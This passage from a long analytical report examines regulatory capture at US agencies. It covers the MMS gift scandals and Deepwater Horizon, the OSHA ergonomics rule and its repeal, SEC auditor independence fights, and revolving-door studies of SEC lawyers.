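Companies could pay some royalties in oil or gas instead of cash. A 60-person office near Denver sold this oil and gas, and brought in nearly half of the agency's revenue. In September 2008 Interior's inspector general, Earl Devaney, sent Congress the results of a two-year investigation of the office. Nineteen employees, almost a third of the staff, had accepted gifts from the companies they dealt with. Two of them had done so more than 135 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. oil agency scandal unfolds*. Employees went on golf outings and a ski trip with industry representatives, and some had sexual relationships with them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior IG's probe finds wide range of improper behavior* (2008) quotes a memorandum in which Devaney described a "pervasive culture of exclusivity."

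The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2008) found that a consulting firm had paid the program's director, Gregory Smith, over $30,000 to market its services to oil and gas companies, most of which had business with his office. Federal News Network reports that employees shared bids with competitors and broke the rules on taking jobs after leaving government, and that at least one official pleaded guilty to a crime.

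Staff let companies revise their bids after winning, which cost taxpayers about $4.4 million, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008). The loss was small compared with the billions of dollars that passed through the office, but losses in this field are rarely measured. It has no bearing on drilling safety, because the office neither wrote safety rules nor inspected rigs. Ken Salazar, who became interior secretary in 2009, began closing the program that year.

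### Inspectors at Lake Charles

The 2010 report covered platform inspectors at the MMS district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Companies invited them to hunting and fishing trips, skeet shoots and crawfish boils. Two inspectors flew on a private plane to the 2005 Peach Bowl, a college football game, with a manager from an offshore production company. Another inspector admitted attending 12 events that companies paid for. Federal rules limited gifts from such companies to $20 at a time and $50 a year. From 2005 through 2009, only one employee in the Gulf region reported any gifts or travel payments on the required forms.

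Larry Williamson, the district manager, said the inspectors had hunted and fished since childhood with the people they inspected. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," he said. The MMS needed inspectors who understood platforms, and around Lake Charles such people had usually learned the work at an oil company. This is close to what Kwak means by cultural capture, although these friendships began before the inspectors took their jobs.

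One e-mail suggests that friendship affected enforcement. In April 2006 an inspector told an acquaintance at ConocoPhillips that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift, but that doesn't quite answer the e-mail, which describes being lenient with friends even without a gift.

The report also contains an unusually direct test of whether inspectors are lenient with future employers. An inspector who had worked for Island Operating Company, a contractor that ran platforms for their owners, joined the MMS in July 2007. Between October 2007 and May 2008 he inspected the company's platforms 47 times and recorded 16 violations. In June 2008 an employee there told him the company wanted to hire him, and he was soon discussing a salary of $65,000. He inspected four more of its platforms that June and July,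 found no violations, and left for the company in August. He should have obtained a written waiver from an ethics counselor before those four inspections.

The timing fits the leniency hypothesis, but four inspections are very few. He had earlier found about one violation for every three inspections, and at that rate an equally strict inspector would find none in four inspections about a quarter of the time. The first 16 violations he found also count against the idea that he was protecting a former employer. Federal prosecutors declined to bring a case.

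Don Howard, a supervisor in New Orleans, did more obvious favors. He accepted trips, meals and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. Then, apparently at Rowan's request, he improperly sent the company a letter ordering it to salvage a rig that had sunk in a hurricane. The letter seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance, so any harm probably fell on insurers. The MMS fired Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to leaving gifts off his disclosure form. Inspectors told investigators that gift-taking fell sharply once he was under investigation. The MMS had already been giving everyone annual ethics training, so the change probably came from seeing a supervisor lose his job.

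### What the regulator missed at Macondo

President Obama appointed a national commission on the spill, and it reported in January 2011. It blamed BP and its contractors first, for a series of mistakes in managing the well. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the commission's findings on the regulator.

The crew were preparing to seal the well temporarily so that BP could return later to produce oil. They ran a negative-pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas pushes in. The readings showed that the cement at the bottom had not sealed the well, but the crew explained them away. They then replaced heavy drilling mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding the gas down. No MMS rule required this test or specified how to run it. The agency had no detailed requirements for testing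 the cement either.

One rule that did apply normally required cement plugs for temporary sealing to sit no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to put its plug 3,300 feet down, which meant removing more mud before the plug was in place. An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The commission could not tell what, if anything, he had done to check that the deeper plug was as safe as the rule required. It attributed the approval to poor training and a lack of guidance, and did not suggest that he had taken favors.

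Other failures at the MMS had little to do with the explosion. The royalty-in-kind office had no role in drilling, and the New Orleans district, not Lake Charles, handled Macondo. The agency had let BP skip a full environmental review and had accepted a spill response plan for the Gulf that listed walruses among the local wildlife. These lapses mattered for the damage and the cleanup, but a better response plan would not have led anyone to read the decisive pressure test correctly. More inspections might not have helped much. MMS inspectors visited the rig in early April and cited no violations, but they could only check compliance with rules that left out the pressure test.

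### Borrowed standards and a rule that took twenty years

The MMS depended on the industry for much of its technical knowledge. Interior's oversight board found that almost half of the inspectors it surveyed thought their training was insufficient, and that some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, said, "Our regulators were consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011). Oil companies could easily outbid the government for first-rate technical people, and the commission wanted the government to pay enough to attract them. Congress had also let the agency's budget fall steeply in the 1990s, just as companies were moving into deep water.

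Many of the agency's rules incorporated standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), both a technical body and the industry's main lobby. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Safety is not proprietary* concludes that lobbying compromised API's work on safety. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. Borrowing standards makes sense when companies know the technology best, but an agency needs enough expertise to recognize when a standard is too weak.

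In 1991 the MMS proposed that each operator have a plan for identifying and managing its own risks. Britain was moving toward this approach after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The API responded with a voluntary standard, and the MMS agreed to wait to see how companies used it. The MMS proposed a partial requirement in 2009, which much of the industry opposed, and still had no final rule when Macondo blew out. The commission found that industry and skeptical political appointees had taken turns blocking or delaying the effort. The White House also resisted a 2003 proposal to make companies report more warning signs, such as gas leaks.

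A binding rule might not have saved the Deepwater Horizon, since BP already had its own safety management system. But from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died in US waters at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, though many of the same companies operated in both places. The comparison covers all kinds of accidents and doesn't adjust for differences in the work, but it makes it harder to argue that the American rules were as strict as the industry could bear.

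### Carrigan's objection

In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) accepts that the MMS looks at first like a clear case of capture, but thinks politics explains its behavior better. The agency had competing tasks, and for decades presidents, Congress and much of the public cared more about production and revenue than about the risk of a spill. In 2008 Congress allowed a long-standing ban on drilling off most of the coast to expire. Three weeks before the explosion, Obama proposed opening new areas to drilling. In Carrigan's view, the MMS did roughly what elected politicians wanted, and the public objected only after the disaster.

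Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes the common view that combining regulation with other missions caused the failures of financial, offshore and nuclear regulators. At the MMS, the staff who collected revenue already worked separately from those who inspected platforms. If the agency's leaders put production first because politicians did, splitting it into two agencies under the same politicians would probably not have changed that.

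This account fits well with the budget cuts and the push for leasing. It cannot explain the misconduct in Lake Charles, because voters did not ask inspectors to accept football trips or overlook violations by their friends. But that misconduct does little to explain why the MMS had no rule on pressure tests, so most of Carrigan's explanation of the blowout holds despite the inspector general's evidence.

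The delayed safety rule is a harder case for him. Wanting more drilling and cheaper gasoline did not mean that voters wanted drilling without safety plans, and the law required the MMS to protect workers and the environment. The industry openly opposed the rule, and it stalled. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for capture, and it is better evidence than the gifts. But it does not show how much the industry's opposition mattered, since appointees who disliked regulation might have blocked the rule without any lobbying. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, because the rules that the MMS did enforce still prevented some accidents.

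### The split and the merger

In May 2010 Salazar announced that he would break up the MMS. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) quotes him as saying that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Royalty collection moved to a separate office under a different assistant secretary. In October 2011 the rest became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leased tracts and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspected platforms and enforced the safety rules. The commission had wanted a more independent safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term, but the two new bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary.

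Michael Bromwich, who ran the agency during the transition, introduced recusal rules for inspectors in August 2010. Inspectors could not inspect any company that had employed them in the previous two years or that employed their relatives or close friends, and they had to report any pressure from companies. Bromwich acknowledged that this would be difficult in small towns where offshore companies were the main employers. Under these rules, the inspector from Island Operating could not have done any of his 51 inspections there. But his colleagues would have had to do the inspections instead, and almost all of those colleagues had also worked for oil companies.

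The Interior Department has since recombined leasing and safety oversight. Secretary Doug Burgum announced the merger in April 2026 and signed the order on July 10, creating the Marine Minerals Administration. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps royalty collection separate and leaves existing safety rules in force. It argues that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems while overseeing the same nearly 1,300 structures. It also attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to operators' failures, not to how the MMS was organized. The commission also mainly blamed the companies, but it found that government oversight had failed too.

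The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, welcomed the merger, saying it would fix inconsistencies and delays, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). Matthew Giacona, the new body's acting director, used to work for the association. He is also acting director of BOEM, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*, so the head of leasing now oversees safety as well. These facts are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that the industry brought about the merger.

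Former investigators of the MMS warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditor to investigate whether it would undermine independent oversight (EIN Presswire, *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*). Salazar had created the separate bureaus by departmental order, so Burgum could merge them the same way, without a vote in Congress.

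Staffing may matter more than the merger. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under Biden and now have about 1,000 (Saving Seafood, 2026). Their work is growing because a 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). They are also taking on seabed mining.

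In August 2026 the merged agency proposed easing the 2016 safety rule for Arctic exploration, including its requirements for relief rigs and blowout containment equipment, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. BSEE had also loosened its own well control rule in 2019, when it was still separate from the leasing bureau. That supports Carrigan's doubt that separation could protect safety rules from a president who wanted them relaxed. A separate safety bureau may still help in smaller decisions that no president follows, such as whether to delay a permit while an engineer checks a cement plug. Burgum's order gives the new agency's director nine months to decide who will have authority over safety enforcement.

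## The Occupational Safety and Health Administration: a workplace regulator limited by Congress

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes safety rules for most American workplaces and sends inspectors to enforce them. Congress imposed the main limits on OSHA, whereas presidents' appointees drove most of the cuts at the EPA. The clearest example is a rule on strain injuries that took OSHA most of a decade to write. Congress and President George W. Bush abolished it in March 2001, nine weeks after it took effect.

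### Injuries that no rule covered

Ergonomics is the design of work to fit the human body. Repeated motions, heavy lifting and awkward postures can cause back strain, tendinitis and carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve problem in the wrist. Employers reported 784,000 such cases in 1992 and 582,000 in 1999, according to *Ergonomics in the Workplace* (Rappaport, 2003), a report by Congress's research service. Workers with carpal tunnel syndrome missed a median of 25 days of work, compared with six for those with sprains.

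Because OSHA had no standard for these injuries, it relied on the general duty clause, a broad legal provision covering recognized hazards that no specific rule addresses. Two *Washington Post* articles, which a Democratic congressman placed in the Congressional Record (1995), show how weak the clause could be. OSHA cited four United Parcel Service (UPS) facilities over how workers sorted and loaded packages, and proposed more than $140,000 in fines. UPS argued that it had not broken any specific standard, and OSHA backed off for lack of evidence.

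A standard would have removed that defense. OSHA took the first formal step toward one in August 1992, when Dorothy Strunk was its acting head. By 1995 Strunk was lobbying for UPS against the standard. A UPS spokesman told Multinational Monitor (1995) that her experience in health and safety was "certainly a reason" for hiring her.

### UPS and the employers' coalition

UPS had a lot at stake. In 1992 its workers suffered 10,555 lifting and lowering injuries that needed more than first aid, and the company paid about $1 million a day in workers' compensation. Its political action committee gave over $2.6 million in the 1994 election cycle, the most of any in the country.

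Other employers worked through the National Coalition on Ergonomics, which the National Association of Manufacturers helped set up after OSHA circulated a draft in 1994. Members paid $5,000 each to join, and the coalition soon had $600,000, according to *Honest Graft* in the union magazine IAM Journal. *Honest Graft* describes UPS as a close ally of the coalition, not a member. The coalition eventually had 300 members, according to *Case Overview, OSHA's Proposed Ergonomics Standards*, an academic study of the lobbying.

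Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. Cass Ballenger, a North Carolina congressman who owned a plastic bag company, had collected more than $65,000 for the party's candidates by asking, "Businessmen, wouldn't you like to have a friend overseeing OSHA?" He became chairman of the subcommittee that oversaw OSHA. In January 1995, about 50 business representatives met to list their complaints, which their lobbyists turned into 30 recommendations. Almost all of the recommendations appeared in the bill that Ballenger's subcommittee produced in June.

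Strunk, a former aide to the full committee, had more access than any other lobbyist, and people in Congress called an early version of the bill "Dottie's draft". The bill, which did not become law, would have stopped OSHA from imposing penalties under the general duty clause.

Strunk's move to UPS is a clear case of the revolving door, but it doesn't support the hypothesis that regulators are lenient towards their future employers. While she ran OSHA, the agency moved towards a standard that UPS later fought, and there is no sign that she did the company any favors. By hiring her, UPS gained her knowledge of the rules and her contacts in Congress.

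### A ban inside a spending law

The bakers' trade association helped block the ergonomics standard early on. Its lobbyist, Robb Mackie, told the political scientist Berry (2000), in *Interview with Robb Mackie*, that five or six lobbyists went to Tom DeLay, a House Republican leader, when OSHA was days from formally proposing the standard. DeLay then got the House to cut $3.5 million from the agency's funds. That was OSHA's estimated cost of putting a standard into effect, according to *Past suggests difficulties ahead for ergonomics rule*, which describes the cut as a threat. Soon afterwards the official in charge of the standard resigned, and OSHA's head announced the same day that no standard would come soon.

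Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican, then added riders to the Labor Department's spending bills that let OSHA keep studying ergonomics but barred it from spending money on issuing a standard. Riders covered fiscal years 1995, 1996 and 1998. The House narrowly voted down the one for 1997, which shows the weakness of riders for an industry, because its allies have to win again every year.

In 1997 House Republicans agreed to renew the rider for only one more year, and the Appropriations Committee put the promise in writing. Baumann (2000) reported in *A Repetitive Problem in the House* that they kept the promise until 2000, when Anne Northup of Kentucky proposed a new rider and many members who had sat on the committee in 1997 voted for it. Bonilla said he had promised only not to raise the subject himself.

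That October, Republican negotiators and the White House agreed that OSHA would issue its rule but the next president would have until June to halt enforcement. *Repetitive-Stress Rule at Core of Dispute* (Grimaldi and Swoboda, 2000) reports that lobbying by business groups, including bakers and parcel carriers, helped defeat the deal. Congress instead sent President Clinton a spending bill that would have delayed the rule, and he vetoed the bill. With no rider in force, OSHA issued the final rule on November 14, a week after the election.

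### What the rule required and what it would cost

The rule covered 6.1 million employers and 102 million workers. Most of an employer's duties began only when a worker reported an injury in a job with certain risks, such as forceful lifting. The employer then had to fix the hazard within 90 days or set up a full program of training, medical care and job redesign. Injured workers moved to lighter duties kept full pay for up to 90 days, and those who could not work received 90 percent of their pay. Critics said these pay requirements amounted to workers' compensation, which is a matter for the states. OSHA replied that workers who feared losing pay would hide their injuries.

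GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2000) reports OSHA's estimates that the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and bring benefits of $9.1 billion. OSHA also estimated that it would prevent 4.6 million disorders in ten years, though half of these were injuries that OSHA assumed went unreported. Leaving those out would lower the benefits by only about a fifth, because OSHA valued them at $7,000 each and reported injuries at $27,000.

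Employers' estimates of the cost of OSHA's proposed ergonomics standards ranged from $18 billion to $91 billion a year. UPS claimed that it alone would spend $20 billion at first and then $5 billion a year, more than OSHA's estimate for all employers combined. OSHA replied that companies had based their estimates on the most expensive remedies, assuming it would require them. *Case Overview, OSHA's Proposed Ergonomics Standards* finds that some business estimates were so exaggerated that lobbyists lost credibility with moderate Republicans. UPS stayed away from OSHA's hearings, where 714 witnesses testified. According to Transport Topics' *OSHA Boss Raps UPS' Absence from Ergonomics Hearings*, the agency's head criticized UPS's absence, and a UPS spokesman called the criticism "a little bit of demagogy".

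But OSHA's cost estimate may have been too low. Heavy Duty Trucking reports a claim by the manufacturers' association that the government's Small Business Administration put the cost at 2.5 to 15 times OSHA's estimate for the proposed rule. Even the low end of that range, about $10.6 billion a year, exceeds the benefits OSHA expected. Those benefits consisted of savings from things like avoiding lost productivity and claims-handling costs, so counting workers' pain would raise them.

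Employers also attacked the science. In its *NCE Letter to Spotila*, the coalition argued that evidence of a "quantitative relationship" between work and injury was "entirely lacking". This was a real difficulty, because a regulator can often set a maximum concentration for a toxic gas, but nobody could say how many lifts of what weight were safe. Mackie complained that the rule gave bakers no clear limit to follow. He also told Berry that he preferred the scientific argument to the one about cost because "people don't care what it costs" when health is at stake, though his reason for choosing the argument does not make it wrong.

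Congress had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research. The academy's reports, the second published in January 2001, found a significant statistical link between work and these disorders but could not explain exactly how work caused them. That evidence was enough to justify some kind of rule, but it left more doubt about whether this rule required the right changes.

### Repeal under the Congressional Review Act

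The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. It limits Senate debate to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. If an agency issues a rule near the end of a session, the next Congress gets a full period to review it. The Congress elected in November 2000 could therefore vote on a rule that OSHA had issued during the previous Congress.

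In March 2001, Congress used the Congressional Review Act for the first time, to overturn OSHA's ergonomics standard. Senators introduced the resolution on March 1 and passed it 56 to 44 on March 6. The House passed it 223 to 206 the next day, and President George W. Bush signed it on March 20. OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2001) then removed the standard from the Code of Federal Regulations. Most employers would not have had to do anything under the standard until October.

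The Act also forbids the agency from issuing a new rule that is "substantially the same" as the canceled one unless a later law specifically authorizes it. Rosenberg (2003), in *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, quotes the sponsors' explanation that this prevents agencies from getting around a repeal. Without the ban, OSHA could have reissued the standard immediately, and Congress would have had to repeal it again. The ban is easier to impose than to lift, because a simple majority of senators can cancel a rule, while a law allowing its return normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

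The Act does not define "substantially the same". Rosenberg doubts that the ban covers a whole subject, and the sponsors wrote that an agency with broad discretion could issue a substantially different rule. Still, the vagueness discourages new attempts, because an agency that guesses wrong could lose years of work in court. During the House debate, a supporter of repeal said that Elaine Chao, the new labor secretary, intended to write a better rule (Congressional Record). In April 2002 the administration instead announced voluntary guidelines and said it would enforce the general duty clause against clearly negligent employers. OSHA has not issued another ergonomics standard.

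Rosenberg thought the circumstances of the repeal were unlikely to recur soon. The repeal had required a controversial rule from an outgoing administration, and then one party in control of the White House and both houses of Congress. Congress did not use the Act again until 2017, when it cancelled 16 rules (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). In 2025 it cancelled 22, more than in all earlier years combined (Ballotpedia, *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every*, 2025).

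The evidence of industry influence is much stronger here than for the EPA, because a lobbyist described how he and a few others got the first restriction. Harm to the public is harder to show. The rule's net benefit depended on a cost estimate that another part of the government reportedly disputed, and reported injuries had fallen by a quarter since 1992 without a rule. (Unions credited OSHA enforcement and joint programs with employers for much of the drop.) Elected politicians also repealed the rule in an open vote, on an issue that both parties had fought over during the campaign. The first riders are harder to defend on those grounds, since Bonilla's language, according to Mackie, went through "below the radar screen" while unions were still recovering from the 1994 election.

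### Fewer inspectors for more workplaces

Through another, much longer-lasting rider, Congress has barred OSHA since the 1970s from spending money to enforce its rules on farms with ten or fewer employees, unless the farm has had a temporary labor camp. OSHA cannot even investigate a worker's death on an exempt farm.

For other workplaces, inspectors have become scarce. OSHA now has 5.0 inspectors for every million workers, the lowest ratio in at least 45 years, and would need 191 years to visit every workplace once. These figures come from the 2026 edition of "Death on the Job", a yearly report by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, as quoted in *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, from Georgetown's Kalmanovitz Initiative. The Economic Policy Institute's *Too many workers die on the job every year* cites an earlier estimate of 185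 years.

Over the 35 years the report covers, OSHA's budget has fallen by 10 percent, while the number of workers it covers has risen by 44 percent and the number of workplaces by 85 percent, according to Common Dreams. The budget per worker has fallen by more than a third, and the budget per workplace by about half. Because the decline was slow and no single vote caused it, it attracted less attention than a sudden loss, such as the National Labor Relations Board's loss of the members it needed to decide cases.

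The AFL-CIO, which wants a bigger OSHA, estimates that the agency would need 191 years to inspect every workplace once, but that average doesn't show how often it inspects the most dangerous plants. One OSHA program directs inspectors to workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. But targeting can miss dangerous places. In 1991 a fire killed 25 people at a food plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, that no OSHA inspector had ever visited. The plant had no sprinklers, and workers could not open its fire doors from inside.

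### What an inspection is worth

Inspectors usually go where the danger is greatest, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections look as if they caused injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen for inspection at random. It matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

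Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. The sample could have been too small to detect a small loss of jobs, and California's inspectors may differ from federal ones. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that inspections are mostly a burden on business, and suggests that having fewer inspectors leads to more injuries.

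Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to firms that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000 and sending them to local media and the trade press, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this threshold to measure the effect of the press releases. A company fined $41,000 has probably done much the same as one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby workplaces improve more after the first case than after the second, the publicity is the likely cause.

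Johnson's data covered about 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* JLC's *Study*, a summary in a building trade magazine, reports that a press release improved compliance at other nearby facilities by 73 percent. Johnson also found fewer injuries, and calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Employers seemed to fear their own workers' reaction. The American Economic Association's summary notes that the effect may therefore weaken as unions and local newspapers decline.

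Press releases cost very little, which makes them especially useful to an agency that Congress keeps short of money. But they cannot replace inspectors, because OSHA has to find a violation before it can publicize one.

### OSHA since 2025

The Senate confirmed David Keeling, Trump's choice to run OSHA, in October 2025. Keeling had spent nearly four decades at UPS, where he was a health and safety executive, before moving to Amazon in 2021. The New York Times' *Trump’s OSHA Nominee Has a History With Heat and UPS Drivers* reported that some workers blamed him for UPS's inaction on heat. Drivers had asked for air-conditioned vans for years, but UPS had resisted while some of them suffered heatstroke.

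When Trump nominated Keeling, OSHA was considering its first national rule on extreme heat, which would require water and rest breaks and could protect up to 36 million workers. Both of Keeling's former employers opposed the rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the article. He knows the hazards of warehouse and delivery work better than most officials could. His decisions in office, starting with the heat rule, will be better evidence than his résumé of whether he favors industry, as was the case with Ruckelshaus at the EPA.

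Congress kept OSHA's 2025 budget at its 2023 level, according to testimony published by the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats, so inflation reduced what the agency could buy. The administration has twice proposed ending grants for safety training, but Congress has refused so far, according to the AFL-CIO's *Hold the Line for Safe Jobs* (2026). In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed narrowing the general duty clause to exclude dangers inherent in work such as professional sports.

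The administration reduced the fines for breaking OSHA's rules, and it did not need Congress to do so. If the agency still issues press releases only for fines above the $40,000 threshold, lower fines will also mean less publicity.

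## The Securities and Exchange Commission: funding threats and what career data show

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets and sues companies that publish false accounts. In 2000, accounting firms and their allies in Congress pushed it into weakening a rule on auditors, partly by threatening its budget. Economists have studied the careers of SEC lawyers to test whether officials are lenient with firms that may later hire them. Similar studies cover patent examiners, bank regulators and credit-rating analysts, and their results conflict.

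### Levitt and the accounting firms

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts. But by 2000, accounting firms made over half of their revenue from consulting, according to Financial Planning's *Auditor Independence Rules Contested*, and they sold it to companies they also audited. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year from auditing a company and $15 million from advising it. If the auditors refuse to approve the accounts and the company leaves, the firm loses $20 million a year instead of $5 million. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, wanted to remove this conflict by separating auditing from consulting.

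The accounting lobby hired Harvey Pitt, a lawyer, to argue that the industry should police itself, according to the public television documentary series Frontline. (Pitt succeeded Levitt as SEC chairman in 2001.) In September 2000 Levitt also received a letter from Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron. PBS reports that David Duncan, a partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had secretly helped write it in consultation with Andersen's lobbyist.

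Members of Congress had started pressuring Levitt months earlier. In April the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw the SEC, warned him of possible hearings on how the agency supervised accountants. Frontline's *letter from house commerce committee* says Levitt took this as a threat to the SEC's independence. Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called for "hard" evidence that auditing had suffered. In a September letter to Representative David Obey, Levitt (2000) worried that the House might impose new cost-benefit requirements that would delay the rule.

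By mid-October the SEC had held four days of hearings and received 3,000 comment letters, according to Investment Executive's *SEC tells Congress to stay out of auditor independence issue*. The profession was not entirely united, and Levitt said the SEC would consider submissions from PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young. He wrote to congressional leaders and members of the appropriations committees, asking them not to intervene (SEC, 2000). Those committees could have attached a rider like the ones that had blocked OSHA's ergonomics standard. Levitt later told reporters, "There were constant threats that our budget would be cut" (Salon, 2002).

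On November 2 Representative Michael Oxley wrote to Levitt suggesting a compromise, according to the SEC Historical Society's list of letters. The SEC adopted a weaker rule that month. It banned some kinds of consulting for audit clients and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and other work (Palmrose and Saul, 2001, *The Push for Auditor Independence*). Audit firms could keep other consulting work if they told the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, about potential conflicts of interest. Levitt told Frontline he would not make the same compromise again.

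Enron collapsed in December 2001, and investors learned that Andersen had approved misleading accounts. The collapse made Levitt look prophetic, and the story of Lay's letter showed how closely an auditor and its client had worked together against the rule. But the collapse did not show that consulting fees had caused the bad audits. Even an auditor who sells no consulting depends on the client for the audit fee, and Levitt himself said that his rule probably would not have prevented the fraud.

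The evidence of industry influence is strong, though much of it comes from Levitt, who had lost the fight and had reason to blame pressure. Harm to the public is less certain, because one bankruptcy is weak evidence of how consulting affects audits in general, and Gramm's request for evidence was reasonable. Congress is entitled to supervise the SEC, but its members had to vote openly to repeal the ergonomics standard, whereas threats to the SEC's budget led to a weaker auditor rule without a vote on it.

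The SEC was also short of experienced people. David Becker, its former general counsel, told the Taipei Times (2002) that in the 1990s "the agency got hollowed out". A backlog of proposed rules built up, and companies waited longer for advice on how to raise money legally. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron's collapse, called for a 77 percent increase in the SEC's annual budget, according to The American Prospect. More money would help the SEC replace people who had left, but it would still be unclear whether the prospect of leaving had affected their work.

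### SEC lawyers who joined law firms

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 58 percent of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 31 percent had joined private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere. Future-employer leniency predicts that those who joined law firms were softer than their colleagues, and expertise signalling predicts that they were tougher.

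The researchers measured toughness by how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the case also involved criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Charging a chief executive takes more work and may antagonize influential people who could hurt the lawyer's career. The researchers did not count wins, because 93 percent of the cases ended in a settlement, which can be a good or a bad result for the SEC.

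Overall, lawyers who left for law firms did about as well as those who didn't, except that they collected more in cases where the SEC won any damages. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. The researchers scored each firm by how many times it appeared for the defense in their sample, so a lawyer who moved to Latham & Watkins, which appeared six times, got a score of six. Moving from the median score to the 75th percentile went with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. (Damages were often small, with a median of $84,000 and a mean of $5.8 million.)

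Expertise signalling predicts this, but talent could also explain it. The best lawyers may win more and also get the best jobs, even if the prospect of those jobs doesn't make them work harder. The researchers adjusted for experience, elite law degrees and each lawyer's estimated chance of leaving, and the results held. They also argue that if talent explained everything, all the good lawyers who left should have had tougher records, not just those who joined specialist firms. That argument isn't decisive, because specialist firms may have hired the most talented lawyers.

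Some results point towards leniency. A later job at a specialist firm was associated with fewer criminal proceedings among lawyers at the Washington headquarters than among lawyers elsewhere. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers, which suggests that former staff may influence their old colleagues. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive, but a comparison with the same lawyers' earlier years covered only 15 people and showed no clear difference. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, the 2015 published version, keeps the findings about Washington and former SEC lawyers in its abstract.

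None of the 336 lawyers in the study joined a law firm that they had faced in one of these cases, so the study could not directly test whether lawyers do favors for the firm that later hires them. It also covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so less visibly by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish a list of the investigations it drops. The researchers tried to get around this by looking at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore, and found no extra leniency in them.

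Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised the same problem in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached court. He did not dispute the study's findings but doubted that any one study could track all the ways the revolving door might affect the agency.

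It is also unclear what law firms are paying for when they hire SEC lawyers. Firms that bring securities lawsuits for investors need much the same skills, and revenue per lawyer at one leading plaintiffs' firm compares well with revenue per lawyer at the top defense firms. Yet SEC lawyers don't move to the leading plaintiffs' firms, according to a study summarized in ProMarket. If employers wanted only skill at building a case, plaintiffs' firms should want these lawyers too. Defense firms may be paying for contacts at the SEC, or for knowledge of how it decides what to settle. SEC lawyers may also prefer defense work, regardless of who wants to hire them.

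### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors, usually for much higher pay. The cover sheet of the examiner's decision prominently shows the law firm's name, so each side knows who the other is.

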